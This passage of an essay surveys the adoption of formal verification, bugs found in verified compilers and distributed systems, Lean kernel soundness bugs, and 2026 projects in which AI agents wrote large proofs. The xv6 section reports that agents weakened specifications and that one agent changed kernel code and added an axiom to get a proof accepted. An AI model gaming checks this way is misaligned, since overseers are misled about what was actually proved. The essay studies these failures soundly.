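| TLA<sup>+</sup> with model checking, AWS | 1994 | 1999 | 2011 | 2014 | 20 | 15 |
| Dafny authorisation engine, AWS | 1969 | 2008 | 2024 | 2024 | 55 | 16 |
| HACL\*, Firefox | 1969 | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 | 48 | 1 |

Redwine and Riddle measured from the original concept, so the sixth column is the fairer comparison. Only Infer took less time than their average of 17 years, and four of the six took longer than their slowest case. These six are also famous successes, so a typical formal method has probably done worse. On this evidence, verification took longer than other software technologies, and proof of functional correctness took much longer.

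The last column shows that in every case, routine use followed within 16 years of the start of work on a tool for a particular kind of program, and in four cases within six years. Most of the delay came before work on the tool began. The totals depend on the choice of starting date. Infer also draws heavily on Hoare's 1969 paper, and counting from there would make its total 45 years instead of 13.

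Pfleeger argues that a technology may suit only some developers, and that one should measure its spread among those. Astrée was never meant for web programmers, and its adoption looks much more complete if its proper audience is the few companies that write flight-control software.

### What the surveys found

Despite this slow adoption, people who have used formal methods tend to view them favorably. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects in 2007 and 2008, mostly from people who had worked on them. Respondents thought formal methods had improved quality in 92% of the projects, and none thought they had made it worse. Formal methods reportedly saved time in 35% of projects and added time in 12%, while they lowered costs in 37% and raised them in 7%. For both time and cost, more than half reported no effect or had no data. Respondents rated 95% of the projects a success.

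For their survey, Woodcock and colleagues sent an open invitation to as many communities as they could. They admit that the replies may over-represent the groups they knew best and probably under-represent people who saw no value in formal methods. The survey shows that formal methods can be worth using, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are.

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, collected replies from 130 of the 170 leading specialists invited, including three Turing Award winners. Only 3.1% called the impact on industrial software development a success, while 63.8% called it a partial success and 29.2% a partial failure. Just over a quarter thought formal methods were ready for extensive use in industry. The respondents had built their careers on the subject, which makes their modest verdict on its impact more believable, but their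 views on who is to blame for that limited impact need more caution.

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports 216 responses to an online questionnaire for people with a background in critical systems. Respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had in the past, but found them hard to use. Gleirscher and Marmsoler take the intention as a sign that people consider the methods useful. They may be right, but it takes no effort to say that one intends to use a method.

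None of the three surveys sampled programmers in general, so they can't show what share of firms use formal methods. Zhang, in *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?*, wrote in 2025 that few technology companies beyond AWS and MongoDB actively used them, but this was an informed impression rather than a count.

### Why adoption was slow

Garavel and colleagues asked their experts what was holding industry back and let them choose up to 12 answers from a list.

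| Limiting factor | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools are limited and not professionally maintained | 66.9% |
| Methods are not integrated into the industrial design cycle | 66.9% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| Methods cost too much for no immediate visible gain | 26.9% |
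| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

Cost ranks surprisingly low on this list, perhaps because the experts seldom paid for the work themselves. The first project is especially expensive. When the avionics firm Rockwell Collins verified the microcode of a processor in the 1990s, it spent more than 300 hours on each instruction. On its next processor, the time per instruction fell almost tenfold, though only for the 54 simplest of 80 instructions. A manager who judged the method by the first project would have had good reason to stop using it.

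For large programs, the effort of proof is probably decisive. A Strange Attractor puts Linux at about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4, and assumes that repeating the seL4 proof would take 8 person-years. If effort grows with the square of program size, proving Linux would take 128 million person-years. Linux is much easier to divide up than seL4, but even if effort grew only in proportion to size, the proof would take 32,000 person-years. A 2008 estimate put the work of building Linux at 7,500 person-years.

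Lack of skills explains less than the experts' ranking suggests, because the skill required depends on the tool. Amazon's engineers learned TLA<sup>+</sup> in weeks, and Facebook's programmers could act on Infer's reports without learning any logic. Skills matter much more for full proof, which Zhang says companies usually get as a custom service from researchers.

The evidence for tools is stronger. Among the projects that Woodcock and colleagues surveyed, the share using model checking rose from 13% in the 1990s to 51% in the following decade, while the use of proof did not change significantly. Both methods faced a shortage of training and indifferent customers, but model checking was far more automatic. The sample was self-selected and underrepresented model-checking specialists, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the contrast fits the table of dates. Hoare, writing in a magazine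 published by the NSA, also came to see powerful tools as the key to getting verification into practice. Universities had little reason to supply such tools. Many of Garavel's experts complained that academics get credit and funding for new results, not for maintaining software.

Weak liability is a harder explanation to test. *Software is infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) argues that the enormous cost of software failures justifies formal verification. But users bear much of that cost, and a firm that doesn't pay for its defects has less reason to prevent them. One of Garavel's experts complained that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development". Adoption has gone further where the maker does pay, as in chips, aircraft and cryptocurrencies, but those fields also differ in other ways. Chips suit automatic tools unusually well, and aircraft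 makers need a regulator's approval.

Another possible reason is that most buyers don't want proof. Few of the experts thought other approaches worked better, but one would expect them to say that. A lack of evidence that proof is worthwhile can't be the whole reason, since Pfleeger describes companies rushing into Java and new management schemes before anyone had shown they worked. miTLS suggests that cheaper proofs would not be enough either. Researchers had already done the proof and were giving the code away, but most developers stayed with OpenSSL.

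## What errors remain in verified systems

A verification delay ends when a team finishes its proof, but it understates the lag in assurance if the team proved the wrong statement or assumed something false. Users then still lack the assurance they think they have. Outsiders can find out how often this happens by looking for bugs in verified systems. Two groups of researchers have done this systematically, one with C compilers and the other with distributed systems.

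### Random tests of C compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the outputs. If two versions printed 7 and a third printed 9, the compiler that produced the third was probably wrong. The method needs programs with only one correct output, which is hard to ensure in C. The language standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and Csmith had to avoid them all.

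Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was one of the 11, but its wrong-code bugs lay outside the proof. Six were in a part of the front end that Leroy's team had not verified. One of them made `-1 <= (1 && x)` evaluate to false, although the right-hand side can only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert put the number −44,432 into a 16-bit instruction field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The proof did not rule this out because the model left out the limit. The assembler, a separate program, rejected the number before it could do any harm.

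CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors after about six CPU-years of testing. CompCert was also the only one with no such errors in its middle end, the part that rewrites programs to make them faster.

This is good evidence that the proof worked, though Csmith's programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the tests did not cover the code that handles those. CompCert is also much smaller than GCC or LLVM and optimises less, so it would probably have had fewer bugs even without a proof. Ordinary debugging also did well on the same test. As LLVM's developers fixed the reported bugs, the share of random programs that LLVM miscompiled fell from 0.03% in version 2.7 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. But those fixes targeted bugs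 that Csmith could find, whereas a proof also covers programs that no tester thought to generate.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet and two other verified research prototypes, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and causing operating-system errors.

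| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check on a photo-sharing program passed whatever the program did |
| Verification tools | 3 | The verifier reported success after a user interrupted it |
| Shim layer | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one |
| Distributed protocol | 0 | – |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim, for example, worked only if each client request arrived in one piece. Networks often split requests, and the server crashed when it received only part of one. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. One of those crashes occurred in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified program. The server ran out of stack memory when it had to list more than 500,000 missed requests, and the proof did not cover memory use.

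IronFleet had no shim bugs and the least unverified code. Its worst problem was in the tools. The developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. A separate build program read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and ignored the next one, which reported the crash. The tools therefore accepted every program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

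The proofs seem to have eliminated the kind of bug they targeted. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four deployed, unverified systems and found protocol bugs in all four, though these made up only 12 of the 555 bugs in the sample, or about 2%. Around 70% were in data storage and management tools, most of which the verified prototypes didn't have. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones were much larger and had far more users.

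In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verification should be compared with other ways of spending the same resources. The objection is right, but nobody has made that comparison. It would mean having a second team build and test a similar system without proof, using as much labour as IronFleet took, and counting the bugs in both.

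### Why errors collect at the edges

In ordinary code, one programming mistake is enough to cause a bug. Fonseca and colleagues point out that in verified code, a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, has to hide the first. Suppose programmers get 1 function in 100 wrong, and 1 specification in 100 has a flaw that would hide the error. If the two are independent, only 1 verified function in 10,000 has a bug. A system with 1,000 verified functions and 100 unverified ones would then average 0.1 bugs in the verified part and 1 in the unverified part, although the unverified part is a tenth of the size.

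When the same person or AI model writes both the code and the specification, errors in the two are less independent, because one misunderstanding can cause an error in each.

In the three distributed systems, the parts with the bugs were usually only a few hundred lines long, so testers can concentrate on them. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found, but they designed it after finding them, so it would probably do worse on a new system.

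### A specification that a useless program satisfies

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone wants a program that takes an even number n, at least 6, and returns two primes p and q that add up to n. They write this specification:

```
p is prime, q is prime, and (p + q) - n = 0
```

It looks correct, and with ordinary integers it would be. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The following program therefore satisfies the specification:

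```
split(n):
    return 3, 3
```

The proof is short. The number 3 is prime, 3 + 3 is 6, and n is at least 6, so 6 − n is 0. Every step is valid, but the program gives the right answer only when n is 6.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this principle to build a misleading version of the conjecture, and six proof checkers accepted it. In a separate audit of 999,998 even numbers, the pair 3 and 3 was wrong for all but one. Testing n = 20 alone would have exposed the flaw, since the program returns two numbers that add up to 6. Replacing the last condition with p + q = n fixes it.

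Another way to catch such flaws is to break a program on purpose and see whether it still verifies. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests. A request to add 1 to a counter could then add 2 if the network delivered it twice, yet the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider duplicate filtering part of the property they had proved. The dispute shows how a user can misjudge what a proof covers by reading more into the property's name than the developers did.

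### The bug in Lean's kernel

People rarely read long proofs written by AI, so they depend even more on the checker. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar had published. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

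In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura explains that the kernel handles certain complicated data types by building a simpler auxiliary type. The bug was that this step dropped any unused parameter before the kernel had checked it. Kumar's proof hid a malformed expression in such a parameter. Lean's front end would have rejected the expression, so the trick needed a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel. An honest proof was unlikely to trigger the bug.

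Kumar published the proof on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction, from which anything follows, and reported it. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour.

Nanoda, an independent checker, had accepted the proof too. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a sign that independent checkers add little. He wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He blamed the size of Lean's kernel, which has built-in rules for things that Isabelle derives from a few axioms, but acknowledged that Isabelle has had such bugs too.

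Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. A second checker therefore does help, provided that users keep it up to date. Lean's September release notes (2026) list three further soundness problems that AI testing found.

The developers' longer-term answer was to verify the checker. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), also by de Moura, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but two very different programs would now have to accept a false result. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes how people used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann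 hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

Other parts of the trusted base have bugs too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in a function that splits text to make Lean display a tiny bogus proof as correct. The kernel's logic was not at fault. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who runs a verified Lean program directly on a processor must also trust Lean's compiler and, by default, LLVM.

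The size of proof projects is also becoming a problem. Con-leche can check Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in 100 seconds. At that rate, an existing project of 50 million lines would take about half an hour. But de Moura says the current way of passing proofs to outside checkers does not scale that far. Even proof checking, the easy part of verification, can fall behind for a while when AI writes proofs this quickly.

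### What "checked in Lean" establishes

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four tests a reader should apply before believing such a result.

1. Does the formal statement match the claim? Buzzard gives a few lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.
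2. Does the code compile? When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of the real theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes.
3. Does the proof use only the standard axioms? An extra axiom could simply assume the result.
4. Does a second kernel accept the proof?

About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code (13%) fail the first test because the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did. For instance, one paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Buzzard expected the other results to pass all four tests, but nobody had yet checked them systematically.

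Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the same tests on 26 Lean files behind that website's own claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site overstated what the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Both samples are small, but in each, overstated wording was a much bigger problem than kernel errors.

### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

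In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that when proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* makes the same argument. Before proving anything about a queue that several programs share, for example, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, and whether to allow for the computer running out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they cite independent studies.

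In one of those studies, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of the accepted statements had the wrong meaning. In another, researchers gave an AI a deliberately false step: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI's formal version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

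Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. In their terms, the task is harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the worst case, and people can rewrite an ambiguous sentence. They also show that OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof does not follow its written one, which matters to readers of the written proof, but the formal theorem is still proved.

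The natural reply to the bottleneck argument is that reading a statement takes far less work than reading its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but its formal proof is 13 million lines long. Comparator, a tool available through Lean's package index Reservoir, lets readers ignore the proof. A person puts the statement in one file, and the tool confirms that a separate file proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms.

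The reply works less well when the statement depends on long definitions. The AI company Axiom's formal theorem classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a careless definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning catches statements that are too strong but misses ones that are too weak, like the Goldbach specification, because they are easier to prove than they should be.

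For software, reading the specification can save even less work. seL4's abstract specification is only 3% of the length of the hand-written proof but more than half the length of the C code. Reading it instead of the proof saves a great deal of work, but someone who would otherwise have reviewed the code saves much less. The specification should still be easier to understand than the code.

Very little data exists on how much labour specifications take. Tolmach and Klaus write that seL4 needed years of expert work on its specification, but the project's own accounts report only half a person-year for writing it. The difference probably depends on whether one counts the work on the Haskell prototype. Neither figure separates the time people spent checking that the specification described the kernel they wanted. The studies of CompCert and the distributed systems counted bugs, not the hours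 needed to prevent them. Researchers could measure the bottleneck by planting errors in specifications and recording how many a reviewer finds per hour, then doing the same with the code.

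## Experiments with AI-written proofs

People wrote most of the proofs behind the historical effort ratios, and the seL4 proofs took about 20 person-years. In 2026 several teams had AI agents write the proofs instead, and at least one team needed far less human labour.

### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, includes a file system and runs on several processor cores. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT describe how they proved it in 102 days with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The developers of xv6 had not planned for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in the kernel beyond fixing bugs.

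The xv6 proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, running on a formal model of a RISC-V processor, so unlike the original seL4 proof, which was about C code, it does not rely on the compiler being correct. The main theorem restricts what can appear on the console. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers the kernel, the shell and six other small programs, and it allows for the power failing at any moment.

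Much of the difficulty comes from the cores running at the same time. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6 and one addition is lost. The kernel prevents this with a lock that only one core can hold at a time. To reason about locks, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a form of separation logic, the theory behind Infer. The logic's main rule is that code may use a piece of memory only if its proof "owns" that memory.

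1. While nobody holds the lock, the lock owns the counter.
2. A core that acquires the lock also receives ownership of the counter.
3. It can then add 1 as if no other core existed, because no other proof can own the counter.
4. To release the lock, it has to give the counter back.

This let the agents work on one function at a time, and it exposed bugs. For example, one lock protects the field that records each process's parent, but the function that cleans up dead processes changed that field while holding a different lock. The proof got stuck because the function never received ownership of the field.

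The project found 11 bugs in xv6, 10 in the kernel and 1 in the search program `grep`. It also found one in the RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates the model into Lean. In one of the kernel bugs, a request to kill process number 0, which doesn't exist, marked an unused slot in the process table as killed. The next process to use that slot died as soon as it started. Kaashoek and Zeldovich weren't confident in their fix for a file system bug until they had proved the fixed kernel correct.

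### Who did what

The agents wrote about 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and tools generated the rest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Many told an agent to finish the proof of a particular function. Claude ran for 2,153 hours in total, often in several sessions at once. These counts are slightly low because about 9% of the session records are missing.

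The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at choosing the concepts to use in the specification. In the file system, they described every operation in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to use. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files and directories first, and the agents then finished the proofs.

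Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame their own incomplete understanding of what they had asked for. They would stop the agent, throw away its work and start again with a more precise goal, and three parts of the project needed three attempts. In another case, an agent had been stuck for about two days on the part of the file system that keeps disk blocks in memory. Two more agents reviewed its design, and the three exchanged about ten rounds of comments in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

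So besides specifying the final theorem, people had to work out why the kernel was correct, in enough detail to give the agents useful intermediate goals. In a project with less expert supervision, this could be a larger obstacle than writing the top-level specification.

People also had to watch for results that the proof checker would accept but that weren't acceptable. In one case, an agent didn't notice that a bug made a function impossible to prove, and it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around the problem. Early on, agents also weakened specifications to make proofs easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, so it was clear which files an agent was supposed to change. An automatic job also listed the axioms the main theorem relied on.

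The most serious case came near the end, when they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished. It replied that the theorem about crashes was vacuous. The theorem assumed that every reboot restored the disk's original contents, so it didn't matter what a crash did to the disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither of them had read in full. They then had to prove a theorem that used the disk's actual contents.

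### What the xv6 proof leaves out

The proof covers safety but not liveness. It rules out wrong output, but a kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to show that it does print. The system also lacks a proof of confidentiality, which seL4 has on some processors, so secrets might still leak from one process to another. If the user overwrites the shell program, the theorem no longer guarantees what will appear on the console, although the kernel still protects its own data.

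Understanding exactly what the main theorem means requires reading about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of the RISC-V model. As with seL4, the definitions are much shorter than the proof (0.3% of its length) but closer in length to the kernel (about 70%).

The hardware model needed testing too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared it with an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk handled requests in the order they arrived, but the emulator's disk could reorder them. They changed the model and had to repair the proofs that depended on it. Some known differences remain, including how the model caches memory addresses.

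### Repairing the proof after changes

The proof is about exact bytes, so even a small change to the C code can move addresses throughout the kernel and break proofs that mention them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would be willing to repair all the broken proofs after each recompilation. The agents did so for 26 source code updates, 25 of which have timing records.

| Repair after a source update | Agent time |
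|---|---|
| Fastest | 2 minutes |
| Median | 35 minutes |
| Slowest | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 together | 39.5 hours |

The median repair needed two prompts, and all 25 repairs together took 1.8% of the agents' time on the project. In the slowest case, a new check in the C code had changed the specification as well as the addresses.

These figures are much better than the history of seL4 would suggest, but most of the updates were probably small. They don't measure how well agents would handle a change like seL4's mixed-criticality scheduler, which altered rules that much of the kernel relied on. Changing existing specifications was also one of the slowest parts of the xv6 project, because many proofs depended on them. One correction to the RISC-V model, which arrived with other updates, took 10.9 hours of agent time to adopt.

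Rebuilding and rechecking the whole development takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. An agent later translated it into Lean with some supervision. The Lean version proves the same results, but is about half as long and checks about five times faster. This strongly supports Heiser's view that one can't judge a proof's efficiency by its length.

### Labour compared with seL4

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked on nothing else for 102 days, they would have spent 204 person-days, or 0.56 person-years, including the time spent building the proof framework. The table compares this total with the three figures for proof effort on seL4.

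| Proof effort | Person-years | Per 1,000 lines of code | Multiple of xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6, including its framework | At most 0.56 | 0.08 | 1 |
| seL4, everything | 20.5 | 2.4 | 28 |
| seL4, without general tools | 11.5 | 1.3 | 16 |
| seL4, forecast for a new, similar kernel | 6 | 0.7 | 8 |

The figure of 0.56 person-years is based on calendar days. If both of them worked every weekend and a normal working year has 220 days, their labour was 0.93 person-years and the 28 in the table becomes 17. Even then, xv6 took much less labour per line than seL4.

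AI was not the only reason for the difference. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who had already worked on verified systems, including FSCQ, and they knew xv6 well. They could start from Iris, an existing framework for separation logic, and from an official model of the processor, while the seL4 team had to build more of its own tools. xv6 is also a teaching kernel, written to be easy to understand, and its code was probably in Claude's training data.

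The two proofs also establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the C code does only what a specification of the whole kernel allows. The xv6 theorem is mainly about the console, though proving it required the agents to prove a specification for every kernel function. In other respects xv6 was harder to verify. Its proof covers several cores, interrupts inside the kernel, a file system, the startup code and the assembly, none of which the 2009 seL4 proof covered.

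The ratio for the same kernel and theorem is therefore hard to estimate. A reduction of at least several times seems likely, since even the forecast for a second seL4, by people who had already done the work once, is eight times higher per line.

The xv6 project also weakens a lesson suggested by the earlier Darlington and Verisoft XT projects, that verifying finished code is much harder than developing the code and proof together. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started with a finished kernel and usually made the proof fit the code, even where the code was awkward. If agents can do most of that extra work, it becomes realistic to verify far more existing software.

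The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and several cloud machines were an additional expense. At the labour rate behind seL4's figure of $362 per line, 0.56 person-years would cost about $78,000. Labour and subscriptions come to about $12 per line, ignoring inflation and the cloud machines. Labour would account for about 96% of that, so cheaper models would hardly reduce the total unless they also needed less supervision.

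The subscription price may understate what the computing cost, because subscriptions charge a flat fee and the project used 235 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output and 174 billion of input. Nearly all of the input was text that the system had stored from earlier requests. *claude vs student rocq proof* reports that pay-by-use charges reached about the same amount, $3,000, in four days.

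### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that covered many more programs than the xv6 project, which verified one small system, but proved much less about each. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, and Zeldovich was one of the researchers. They used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

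The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzz-tests open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a library many generated inputs and checks for crashes. The researchers turned these tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the program must exit normally for every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

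A fuzz test might read its input as a list of numbers and pass it to `largest`. With an empty input, the function would try to read `a[0]`, which doesn't exist, so the proof would fail and reveal the problem. If the programmer made the function reject empty lists, the proof could succeed. But it would also succeed for a version of `largest` that always returned 0, because the proof only rules out crashes.

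Using fuzz tests largely avoids the specification bottleneck, because developers had already written the tests and "does not crash" means much the same thing for every program. But the proofs establish a weak property, and only for the code that the 239 tests can reach.

The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 750,000 lines per test. OpenNET, a Russian technology news site, reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026), or about 33 lines per instruction. The kernel-specific part of the xv6 proof has 83 lines per instruction, but it proves far more than the absence of crashes, so the lower ratio doesn't mean the library proofs are more efficient.

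Claude also found hundreds of bugs that OSS-Fuzz had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues complained that there was no objective evidence that proof worked better than ad hoc testing. These bugs are good evidence that proof can work better. But Anthropic says that AI can now find bugs easily, so Claude might have found many of these just by reading the code. A fairer comparison would give the same model the same computing budget to look for bugs without proving anything.

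OpenNET reports that the proofs do not model problems caused by multithreading, by libraries that load while a program runs, or by misbehaving hardware. The proofs cover only code compiled for RISC-V, whereas most servers and personal computers use x86 or Arm processors. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different instructions, which need their own proof.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering everything a Linux process does when it runs one 64-bit x86 program. Leip's company, Zellic, did the work with V12, using AI models under expert guidance. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind, and acknowledges that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. The proof covers only one program, a much smaller scope than the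 123 libraries.

Anthropic and Theorem also tried proving stronger properties of a few programs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. The usual version of Python has no official formal specification, so that description could have been wrong. To check, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both Claude's interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the disagreements were all known edge cases.

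Theorem has published the library proofs, so other researchers can examine them, as the definition of assurance requires. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifying the environment in which a program runs, already uses them.

### Where AI provers still fail

Published successes may again give too favourable a picture. *claude vs student rocq proof*, from April 2026, describes a failed attempt. Over four days, Claude went through more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, sometimes with several agents in parallel, but left five lemmas assumed without proof. A student, Aleksandr Pak, then spent two days on the problem, keeping the one useful part of Claude's work, simplifying another part of the argument and making progress where Claude had been stuck. As with xv6, the agents needed someone to find a better way of stating the problem.

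Benchmarks show how quickly the models have improved, but they are a poor guide to how well the models handle whole projects. AutoVerus, an agent system using the 2024 model GPT-4o, proved 90% of 150 small Rust programming exercises. RagVerus used the same model on real systems code and proved 20% or less of the tasks in three of its four projects. AI provers have since reached 77.6% on one test of theorems from the seL4 proofs and 51.67% on another. The tests differ, so these scores can't be used to compare the provers.

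Even a score of 77.6% wouldn't mean that AI could do 77.6% of a project like seL4. A benchmark supplies each theorem in a form that someone has already proved. In a new project, people or agents have to work out which theorems they need, and many of their first attempts at stating them will be false or useless. The theorems also depend on each other. If a result needs ten lemmas and a prover has an independent 77.6% chance of proving each one, it will prove all ten only about 8% of the time. Retrying helps with difficult lemmas, as long as they're true.

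Other projects have divided the work much as the xv6 project did. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about part of a compression library. Over 1,595 sessions on one decoding function, agents wrote proofs and propagated changes through them, while people kept control of the models and specifications.

AI can work with less guidance when a person has already found the argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the 13-million-line Lean proof that Buzzard later examined. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Andrew Wiles had published the original proof in 1995, and checking its 129 pages had taken months. The computer-checked proof came 31 years later, and a community project to produce one had been under way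 since 2024. Most software has no written proof to translate, so the result is better evidence of how much work it takes to formalise a known argument than of how much it takes to find one.

### Whether building has sped up even more

AI has made building software faster as well as making proof cheaper, so cheaper proof alone doesn't mean that assurance is catching up. AI wrote one bootable kernel in 38 minutes, while the xv6 proof took 102 days, nearly 3,900 times as long. The comparison is very rough, since the bootable kernel may do much less than xv6 and may be full of bugs. But it fits the earlier example of falling labour costs, in which the ratio of proof to building got worse even though verified software became much cheaper.

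If a team will use new code only after someone proves it, 102 days is a short wait compared with the years that new features of seL4 waited. If the team can use the code straight away, the code might go through many versions in 102 days, so quick repairs would matter more than a quick first proof. The median repair time of 35 minutes for xv6 is encouraging because writing the new kernel took about as long.

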